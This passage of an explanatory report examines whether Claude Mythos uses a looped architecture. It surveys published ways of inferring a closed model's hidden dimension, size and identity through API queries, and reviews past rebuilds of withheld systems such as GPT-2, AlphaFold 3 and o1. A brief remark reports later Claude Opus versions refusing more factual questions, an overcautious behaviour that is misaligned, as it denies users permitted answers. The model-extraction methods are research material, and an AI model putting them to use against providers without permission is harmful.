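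That is still a 4.9-fold saving, but a better model also makes fewer mistakes and follows fewer false leads. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, yet nobody takes this to mean that Sol's reasoning is harder to interpret.

### How far weak evidence can move a guess

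Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much a result like this should change someone's mind. The odds of a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose that before seeing any scores, someone thought there was a 10% chance that Mythos was looped, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a looped model from Anthropic would have a 60% chance of such a lead on GraphWalks, and an ordinary one a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of 14%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how little evidence changes the probability when it is fairly likely under both hypotheses. To raise the probability from 10% to 50%, the lead would have to be nine times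 as likely for a looped model as for an ordinary one.

Adding more benchmarks provides limited extra evidence, because a generally stronger model would do better on all of them. If GraphWalks, the Mathematical Olympiad, BrowseComp and a programming test each contributed an independent factor of 1.5, the probability would rise to 36%. But much of their evidence overlaps, so the actual rise would be smaller.

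OpenMythos as a whole is less likely to be right than its central guess, the loop, because it also includes a mixture of experts, compressed attention memory, an adapter for each pass and learned halting. If the loop had a 14% chance of being right and each of the other four parts had an independent 50% chance, Gomez would have less than a 1% chance of being right about everything.

### What would refute the guess

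Çelebi described OpenMythos as a falsifiable hypothesis in the form of code. A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. The claims about the program are falsifiable, and the crash at the seventeenth pass refuted one of them. The claim about Mythos is falsifiable too, since Anthropic could publish the design, but it is much harder for outsiders to refute.

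A model's answers can make it more or less probable that the model contains a loop, but they can't prove it or rule it out. A looped network that runs one layer sixteen times gives exactly the same answers as a network without a loop that has sixteen separate layers, each with a copy of that layer's weights.

A better test than GraphWalks would give Mythos and Opus 4.6 short texts containing chains of facts to follow, and gradually lengthen the chains without letting the models write out their reasoning. Short texts would remove the advantage of better long-text training, and the ban on written reasoning would stop the models from working through the chain on the page. If the models did equally well on single facts but Mythos could follow much longer chains, it would probably be doing more steps of computation per token. Those steps could come from a loop, but also from an ordinary network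 with more layers. If Mythos showed no such advantage, the case for a loop would be weaker.

Response times are another possible clue, because a model that has learned when to stop looping might spend longer on difficult tokens. But a loop can also work without learning when to stop, so an even pace would not rule it out. According to the automated review on tonyzdev's page, OpenMythos never leaves the loop early when it uses stored keys and values, which is the usual way to generate text.

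Evidence from inside the company would be far stronger. A weights file doesn't record repeated passes, but a network built to Gomez's plan would contain distinctive tensors, including the values that determine A and a table with one row per pass. If the file contained a hundred differently trained layers and nothing like these tensors, a loop would be very unlikely. The code that runs the model would show for certain whether it loops.

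The public learned that GPT-6 Astra might use a loop from press reports, not outside tests (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, 华尔街见闻 reports. A similar statement from Anthropic would not settle whether Mythos is looped, because a few layers run many times can be as deep as many layers run once.

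Gomez could make his guess easier to refute by being more specific. His configurations vary so much that many looped designs would resemble OpenMythos in some way. If he predicted one configuration for Mythos, including the numbers of passes and stored layers, Anthropic's eventual disclosure of the design could prove him wrong on each point.

TechBriefly reports that he has also said the code is useful for research whether or not Mythos is looped. The experiments by tonyzdev and PEPPERCORN support this, but they are not evidence about Mythos itself. Even if someone trained OpenMythos to match all of Mythos's scores, this would prove only that the design can reach that level, and Anthropic might have reached it another way.

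## What can outsiders measure about a closed model by querying it?

Researchers have learned more about the design of closed models from exact token probabilities and response times than from benchmark scores. In 2024, two teams used these probabilities to measure the hidden dimension of OpenAI models whose design the company had not published. Companies have since restricted access to the probabilities, and the methods that still work give less precise estimates.

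### Why a model's outputs reveal its hidden dimension

A transformer computes its logits in its last step by multiplying the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, W. The smallest GPT-2 produces 50,257 logits, but they all depend on the 768 numbers in that hidden state. The logits are therefore related to each other in fixed ways that an outsider can detect.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and W turns the pair into these five logits:

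a, b, a + b, 2a − b, b − a

Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (private) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, −2 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 5, −3 |

An outsider sees only the logits. The second list is not a multiple of the first, so the hidden state must contain at least two numbers. The third list equals the second minus the first in all five places. If the hidden state had contained three numbers, the third list would almost certainly not have been a mixture of the first two. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists, because only two numbers can vary. The *rank* of a collection of outputs is the largest number of them that are not mixtures of one another. Here the rank is two, the same as the hidden dimension.

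The same reasoning applies to a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, but an outsider needs more than 4,096 outputs before new ones stop adding anything. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. If the columns of H are the hidden states and the columns of Q are the resulting logits, then Q = W·H. The rank of Q can't exceed the hidden dimension, and equals it if W and H both have full rank, meaning that neither leaves a dimension unused.

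APIs that give probabilities usually report their logarithms, not the logits. This makes little difference, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same. Rounding errors matter more, because they make each new output only approximately a mixture of earlier ones. Researchers therefore compute the *singular values* of the collected outputs, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction, and look for the point where these values suddenly drop almost to zero.

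Carlini and colleagues used this method to estimate the hidden dimension of six open models. Five estimates were within one of the published value, including the one for LLaMA 65B, whose hidden dimension is 8,192. For the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the trained network uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### The measurements of 2024

At the time, OpenAI's API showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its *logit bias* feature also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. Researchers could combine the two to work out the logits of the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to do this with five models.

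| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the matrix W, up to an unknown transformation, for $4 and $12. They estimated that doing the same for the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try it. W is only the network's last layer, which is not enough to run a copy of the model, and the team saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers.

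Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the measured rank.

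This guess is less certain than the measurement, because hidden dimensions are not always powers of two. The hidden dimension of babbage-002, for example, is 1,536. The measured range also includes 4,608, which is a multiple of 128. OpenAI asked the other team to withhold the figures for closely related versions of the model, which could have settled the question.

Finlayson and his co-authors also inferred that GPT-3.5 used around seven billion parameters for each token, since most known transformers with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. In a network built like GPT-2, each layer has about 12·d² weights, where d is the hidden dimension. With d = 4,096, 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion weights and 64 layers about 12.9 billion. The estimate therefore assumes that OpenAI chose a typical number of layers. The researchers acknowledge that a mixture of experts could also have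 many more parameters in total than it uses for each token.

### Recognising a model by its outputs

The relationships between logits can also identify a model. In the toy example, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fifth is the second minus the first. The model could therefore produce 4, 3, 7, 5, −1 but not 4, 3, 7, 5, 0. A model with a different W would have different relationships between its logits.

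Finlayson and colleagues used these rules as a signature to tell one saved stage of the small open model Pythia-70M from the stages just before and after it. Customers could use the same test to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the model's logits change but the rules stay the same, the company may have altered the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of the network. If the rules change too, the company has changed the last layer, probably by retraining the whole model.

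A signature could also settle disputes about whose model a company is selling. Finlayson (2026) used the example of Reflection 70B in the lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*. Its developer announced Reflection 70B in September 2024 as the world's top open-source model. Three days later, a user on X alleged that the model's API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "claude" from the replies.

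However, anyone who collects enough outputs can learn these rules and forge outputs that follow them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a signature that is much harder to forge. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before multiplying it by W. In the toy model, this would keep the pair (a, b) on a circle, which W would stretch into an ellipse. In a real model, the ellipse has thousands of dimensions.

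Checking whether an output lies on a known ellipse is much easier than working out an unknown one. At September 2025 prices, the queries needed to work out the ellipse would have cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, and the team's rough extrapolation for the 70-billion-parameter model was thousands of years. A company could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then confirm that the model had produced a disputed output without having the rest of the weights. This check requires the output's probabilities, not just its text.

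### What companies changed, and what still works

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested removing logit bias, adding noise to the results, or blocking requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities. They also showed that a company could mislead outsiders by adding dimensions filled with random noise, which made the hidden dimension of the smallest GPT-2 look like 1,024.

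Providers introduced the restrictions gradually. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which was enough for a slower version of the measurement. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models. If Anthropic still provides none, no method based on rank can work on Claude Mythos.

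*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most providers had removed logit bias and showed at most the log-probability of the token the model had produced. The paper's method, NightVision, can still work with only those log-probabilities. It samples from the same prompts many times, until enough tokens have appeared under every prompt to fill a table of their log-probabilities. The rank of the table again indicates the hidden dimension.

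The results are much less precise than those of 2024. On 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve, while the worst estimates were off by 49% to 64%. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model and cost 12 to 190 times as much as the earlier approach. At Mythos's current input price of $8 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $3.2 million. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and a wider model needs a larger table.

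Ellis and colleagues also used response times to estimate the number of layers. When a prompt is very long, most of the delay comes from attention, whose cost grows with the square of the prompt's length. They modelled the time as

T ≈ β·L·ℓ²·d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden dimension. The constants α and β come from timing open models. Suppose an open model with 32 layers and a closed one have the same hidden dimension, but the closed model's time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ². The estimate for the closed model is then 48 layers. If the hidden dimension is wrong, the number of layers will be wrong too, since the slope depends on the product of the two.

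Given an accurate hidden dimension, estimates of depth and total parameters were off by about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller models. The Qwen3.5 models needed a different value of β from the others, and the team had not tested the timing method on varied serving systems. A company's choice of chips and software could therefore distort the result considerably.

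Looping would also distort size estimates based on response time, because response time depends on how many layers the model runs, counting repeats, rather than how many it stores. Someone who timed the default OpenMythos network could mistake it for an ordinary twenty-layer network and overestimate its parameter count.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

A company that sells access to a model can hide the model's output probabilities, but it can't easily stop customers from asking factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the answers to such questions to estimate parameter counts. A model can't work out the founding year of a provincial university the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store the year in its weights. Earlier research found that transformers store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that correctly answers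 more questions about obscure facts should generally be larger.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Portugal to the specialities of little-known computer scientists. He tested open models whose size is public and fitted a straight line:

A = α·log₁₀(N) + β

A is the model's score between 0 and 1, and N is its number of parameters in billions. Solving the formula for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. In the first version of the paper, fitting the formula to 89 open models gave an α of 0.147 and a β of 0.132. GPT-5.5's estimated size was 9.7 trillion parameters, about six times that of the largest open model used in the fit.

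The scale is logarithmic, so with that value of α, ten extra percentage points in score multiply the estimated size by 4.8. The result therefore depends heavily on how the questions are scored. Two readers who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code for a post on the forum LessWrong and found problems with the scoring.

Li deducted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. The paper said that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often. Removing the floor lowered the average score of models under a billion parameters from about 0.05 to −0.39, but that of models over 500 billion only from 0.57 to 0.51. The line became steeper, so a difference of ten percentage points in score then corresponded to only a 2.3-fold difference in size.

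Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names that several established researchers share. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only answer counted as correct was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica have capes of the same name. The answer key also gave the wrong mountain as the highest in Bangladesh. Removing the flagged questions and the floor lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion.

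They did not claim this was the true size. The corrected line fitted the open models less well, and its 90% prediction interval was a factor of 5.7 in each direction. They took the gap between 9.7 and 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices. They confirmed that scores on these questions about obscure facts rise with size, and that newer open models score no higher than older ones of the same size.

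Li then revised the paper, thanking both reviewers. He removed 89 questions, stopped penalising wrong answers and added more open models. The three analyses give very different figures for GPT-5.5:

| Analysis | Treatment of wrong answers | Estimate (trillions) | 90% interval (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | lose a point, but no tier falls below zero | 9.7 | 3.2–29 |
| Re-analysis | lose a point, with no floor | 1.5 | 0.3–8 |
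| Revised paper | score zero | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |

Results on open models don't show which scoring rule is best. Li reports that changing the penalty barely affects how well the line fits those models, but it changes some estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three. Only two of the model sizes he used to fit the line are around a trillion parameters or more, so there is little data to check the line against in that range. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three of the true size, but the prediction for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron was about 490 billion.

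Refusals can also lower the estimates, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, tested without written reasoning, fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. He attributes this to the later versions refusing more often, not to Anthropic building smaller models.

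The revised paper includes Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Li estimates that the model has 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The largest OpenMythos configuration has one trillion parameters, just below that interval. This is weak evidence against that configuration, but it isn't evidence against a larger network with the same design.

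### Estimating size from price and speed

A model that uses more parameters for each token needs more computation, so it should cost more to run and produce text more slowly. The research group Epoch AI used speed and price to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, The Decoder reports. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens, much faster and cheaper than the original GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4o was far smaller than the original, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters.

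Alan D. Thompson, who publishes a table of model sizes, quotes an Epoch AI estimate of about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's o1, with a warning that it could easily be off by a factor of two. Li's first version estimated 3.5 trillion, more than seventeen times as many, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong.

Prices also depend on what a company wants to charge. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Google sells two of its models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price, and scheduled both prices to double on 1 December 2026. Size estimates based only on price would rise on that date even if the models themselves hadn't changed. Companies can set speed less freely, but it also depends on the chips and on how many customers share them.

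Comparing a size estimate based on factual recall with one based on speed could in principle reveal something about a model's architecture. Recall depends mainly on how many parameters the model stores, while speed depends on how much computation it does for each token. A looped model would therefore seem larger when judged by speed than by recall, and a mixture of experts would seem smaller. Gomez proposes that Mythos has both features, so the two effects could cancel out, and the errors in current estimates are large enough to hide either one. No method described here can establish whether a closed model loops, how many experts it has or how its developer trained it.

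| Design fact | Method | Reliability | Can the provider block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | Rank of outputs covering many tokens | Exact for five OpenAI models in 2024 | Yes, and most have, by removing logit bias and limiting log-probabilities |
| Hidden dimension | Rank, using only the log-probability of each token produced | Off by 23% on average for open models up to 30 billion parameters | Yes, by returning no log-probabilities |
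| Which model produced an output, or whether its last layer has changed | Signature in the log-probabilities | High if log-probabilities for enough tokens are available | Yes, by returning no log-probabilities |
| Number of layer runs | Response time for long prompts | Off by about half for open models above 3 billion parameters | Partly, by adding delays, which makes the service slower |
| Total parameters | Recall of obscure facts | Usually within a factor of three for open models, but poorly tested above a trillion parameters | Not easily, though refusals lower the estimate |
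| Approximate size | Price and speed | Off by a factor of two or more | Partly, since the provider sets the price and chooses the hardware |

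## How well have earlier rebuilds of withheld systems worked?

Outsiders can measure little of a closed model's design, so anyone who wants a similar model has to build one. Researchers have done this several times since 2019, after developers withheld code, weights or training methods. Their attempts give some idea of how long withholding delays others and how closely the copies match the originals.

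### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, a lot at the time. The company released a technical paper and the smallest version, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The architecture was never secret, since anyone could read it from the small model and scale it up. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

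Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, announced a copy of the largest version of GPT-2 in June 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. Google lent him a cluster of chips more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week of training. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July.

The copy turned out to be much worse than the original. Leahy published these perplexities (lower is better) in an *Addendum*, after OpenAI had helped him evaluate the model:

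| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model wrote worse text than the smallest GPT-2. He had enough hardware, so he blamed differences in the training setup. OpenAI's paper had not explained how the learning rate changed during training or how the program joined separate texts. Leahy also used a different method for adjusting the weights because the usual one needed too much memory. He decided not to release the model.

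Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, had more success in August. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. They collected web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had, but had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the text. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets and published the model's weights.

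The students had no experience with language models, but they had a better starting point than Leahy. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that another research group had already trained, and kept most of its settings. This probably explains much of the difference in results, because Grover's settings supplied details that OpenAI's paper had left out.

In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI, which had been releasing larger versions in stages, released the largest on 5 November. By then, OpenAI had withheld the full model for almost nine months, and the students' copy had been public for more than two months.

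Rebuilding GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He can now train a model with a higher benchmark score than GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. He estimates that the cost has fallen about 2.5-fold every year.

A copy can beat the original on one measure, though, and fall short on another. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes training networks the size of the smallest GPT-2. Thomas's best network had a perplexity of 27.8 on text he had held back from training, against 33.1 for OpenAI's (lower is better). But after the same brief training to follow instructions, his scored 18.75 on a test of that skill and OpenAI's scored 25.66. Thomas suspected that OpenAI had trained on more text, but doubling his own training barely helped. He could not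 check, because OpenAI never published how many times it had gone through its data.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins together with other molecules, such as DNA or drugs. Google DeepMind described it in the journal *Nature* in May 2024. The paper included *pseudocode*, which describes the algorithms step by step but can't be run on a computer. It did not include the program or its weights. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only on a website that allowed ten predictions a day and restricted which drug-like molecules they could study.

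Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports on a protest letter from researchers, including one who had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code. They predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort". The journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said biosecurity was one factor *Nature* considers when authors withhold code.

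An opinion piece published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly cited biosecurity as its reason for restricting access to AlphaFold 3. A *Nature* news story reprinted by Human Progress reports that the company wanted to balance access for researchers with its commercial interests. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

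The first rebuilds took about as long as the protesters had predicted. By October 2024, Chai Discovery had published Chai-1. It reported a 77% success rate for Chai-1 on PoseBusters, a test of how accurately a program places small molecules in proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code for non-commercial use on 11 November, as Goddard (2024) announced in a mailing-list post, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. Scientists still had to apply for the weights.

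Researchers at MIT posted their paper on Boltz-1 later that month, too soon after the code release to have relied on it. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) explains that they first reproduced the published design and then changed parts of it. For example, DeepMind's pseudocode sends the same input through two operations and adds the results. The MIT team ran them one after the other, so that the second could use the result of the first, and found that this worked better.

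AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time to train as Boltz-1. On the MIT team's test set of 541 structures, the differences between the two in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules were small enough that they could have been due to chance. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead in overall accuracy, probably because DeepMind trained it on extra RNA and DNA data.

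Much of AlphaFold 3's training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, so these teams had an advantage that people trying to rebuild a language model usually lack. The MIT team could use the same archive with the same cut-off date.

ByteDance followed with Protenix in January 2025. A consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University took much longer to release OpenFold3. AlQuraishi's group started from the published pseudocode, according to GEN. By the time it launched a first version on 28 October 2025, almost eighteen months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, it had also studied DeepMind's code (Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*).

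In March 2026, the OpenFold Consortium published a second version along with its training data. The team had trained it with 256 Nvidia H100 chips on data that included predicted structures for about 13 million protein sequences. It had also found several bugs in the first version, including one where the program multiplied the identification numbers of two protein chains instead of checking whether they were the same.

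The *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* concludes that no rebuild has fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. The gap is clearest for antibodies, the proteins that immune systems use to recognise viruses and other invaders. In one benchmark cited in the review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models tested. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that AlphaFold 3's creators know technical settings and small tricks that they never wrote down.

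### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and did much better than earlier models on mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and longer reasoning. It withheld the algorithm, the data and the weights, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

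Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, and a paper describing how it was trained. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's training at $294,000. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and about $5.6 million for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on.

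DeepSeek's R1 roughly matches the results of OpenAI's o1, but outsiders don't know how similar the two methods are. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately. In February 2024, before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1.

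Other developers then tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results, including researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, who described their attempt in *DAPO* (2025). DeepSeek had applied its reinforcement learning method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weights model, which then scored 47% on the AIME. The *DAPO* team used the same model and algorithm but at first reached only 30%. After several changes to the training, they reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They had DeepSeek's paper and the open weights, but still had to work out important parts of the method themselves.

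### GPT-4

Nobody has officially confirmed the design of GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it withheld the architecture, size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In June, the programmer George Hotz claimed on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight networks with 220 billion parameters each. A month later, the newsletter *SemiAnalysis* described a mixture of sixteen experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total. The two totals are close, since eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, but the numbers of experts differ.

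Later evidence made the rumour more plausible but didn't confirm it. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, so Huang may have known, but he may also have been repeating published estimates. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a mixture-of-experts model. This shows that OpenAI has used the technique, but not that it used it in GPT-4.

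Other companies caught up with GPT-4 anyway. According to Lambert, Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. Meta reported that the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-4. Meta chose not to use a mixture of experts, to keep training stable. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, as rumoured, Meta matched it with a substantially different architecture.

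### What made rebuilding fast or slow

| Original | Published at first | Withheld at first | Rebuild or rival, and delay | Cost or computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Paper, architecture, smallest model | Larger models, data, training code | Leahy's copy, 4 months | €600–800 plus donated computing | Much worse |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Same | Same | OpenGPT-2, 6 months | About $50,000 | Similar on most datasets |
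| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Paper, pseudocode | Code, weights | Chai-1, 5 months; Boltz-1, 6 months; Protenix, 8 months | Boltz-1: about a quarter of the original's computing time | Close on many tests, behind on antibodies |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Same, with code after 6 months | Weights restricted | OpenFold3, almost 18 months | 256 H100 chips for the second version | Close on many tests, behind on antibodies |
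| o1 (2024) | General approach, test results | Algorithm, data, weights | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months | $294,000 plus about $5.6 million for the base model | Level on mathematics, behind on science |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results | Architecture, size, data, training method, weights | Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months | Up to 16,000 H100 chips | Similar performance, but a different design if the rumour is right |

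A detailed paper made rebuilding faster. Three teams produced close copies of AlphaFold 3 within eight months of its publication, whereas Meta, which had no description of GPT-4 to follow, took twice as long to match it. Meta also had to train a far larger model, so the missing description accounts for only part of the delay.

DeepSeek's rebuild of o1 was faster still, although OpenAI had disclosed little about the model. DeepSeek already had a strong base model and a reinforcement learning algorithm. o1 also showed that training a model to reason at length could produce good results, which gave competitors a reason to spend money on it. It is hard to say how much this sped up DeepSeek's work, since the company was already doing related research.

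Computing power was necessary but did not guarantee a good copy. Leahy had more powerful hardware than OpenAI but produced a much worse model. Good data and training settings made a large difference, and developers often leave these out of their papers. Someone trying to rebuild Claude Mythos would have less information than any of the teams that copied GPT-2 or AlphaFold 3, because they would have only guesses such as *OpenMythos* instead of a published design.

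### The failures that nobody reports

These cases probably make rebuilding look easier than it is, because people are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose twenty teams try to rebuild a model and five succeed. If all five publish their results but only one in ten of the other teams does, the public will hear of five successes and one or two failures. The success rate will seem to be about 77% instead of 25%.

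OpenAI counted more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but not how many had tried, so the count doesn't give a success rate. The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember AlphaFold 3 and o1 partly because others matched them, and a system whose method remains secret may never attract a public attempt to rebuild it.

Some reported successes are also wrong. Leahy announced his copy before he had evaluated it properly, and some of the test text had leaked into his training data. Without OpenAI's help, he might have kept believing that he had matched GPT-2 in four months. Outsiders often can't compare a copy with the original, because the developer controls access to the original.

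However, some rebuilds that appear to have failed only need more time. DeepMind never released the code for its chess program AlphaZero, but a public project rebuilt it as Leela Chess Zero. In the comments on Retraction Watch's article, one reader said Leela was clearly weaker than the original. Another replied that it had probably overtaken AlphaZero years earlier.

### Whether the feared misuse followed

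GPT-2 is the clearest test, because OpenAI had described the misuse it feared. In November 2019, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But withholding the largest model did little to limit how convincing such text could be. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the largest model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility on average, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public.

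The lack of known misuse could mean that OpenAI's caution worked or that GPT-2 was not useful enough to be worth misusing. The second explanation seems more likely, because OpenGPT-2 had been freely available since August without any known harm. Propagandists did adopt language models later, and in 2024 OpenAI began publishing reports on influence campaigns that had used its models. The people running those campaigns could use ChatGPT, so they had no need to rebuild a model.

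The other cases are weaker evidence about whether secrecy prevents harm. There is no well-known case of someone using a rebuilt AlphaFold 3 to cause harm, but biosecurity was not DeepMind's stated reason for withholding the code. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding o1's full reasoning included user experience and competitive advantage. GPT-2's harmless record is also a poor guide to Claude Mythos, which is far better at attacking software.

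## How much of a model's capability comes from its architecture?

Suppose Anthropic confirmed that Claude Mythos has exactly the architecture Gomez proposes in OpenMythos. A developer who wanted a similar model would know what to build but would still have to train it. The value of the confirmation would depend on how much that training costs and how much of the cost a better architecture can save.

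### What training costs

Developers measure the computation that goes into training, or *compute*, by counting additions and multiplications. A common rule estimates the total number of operations as

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters the network uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

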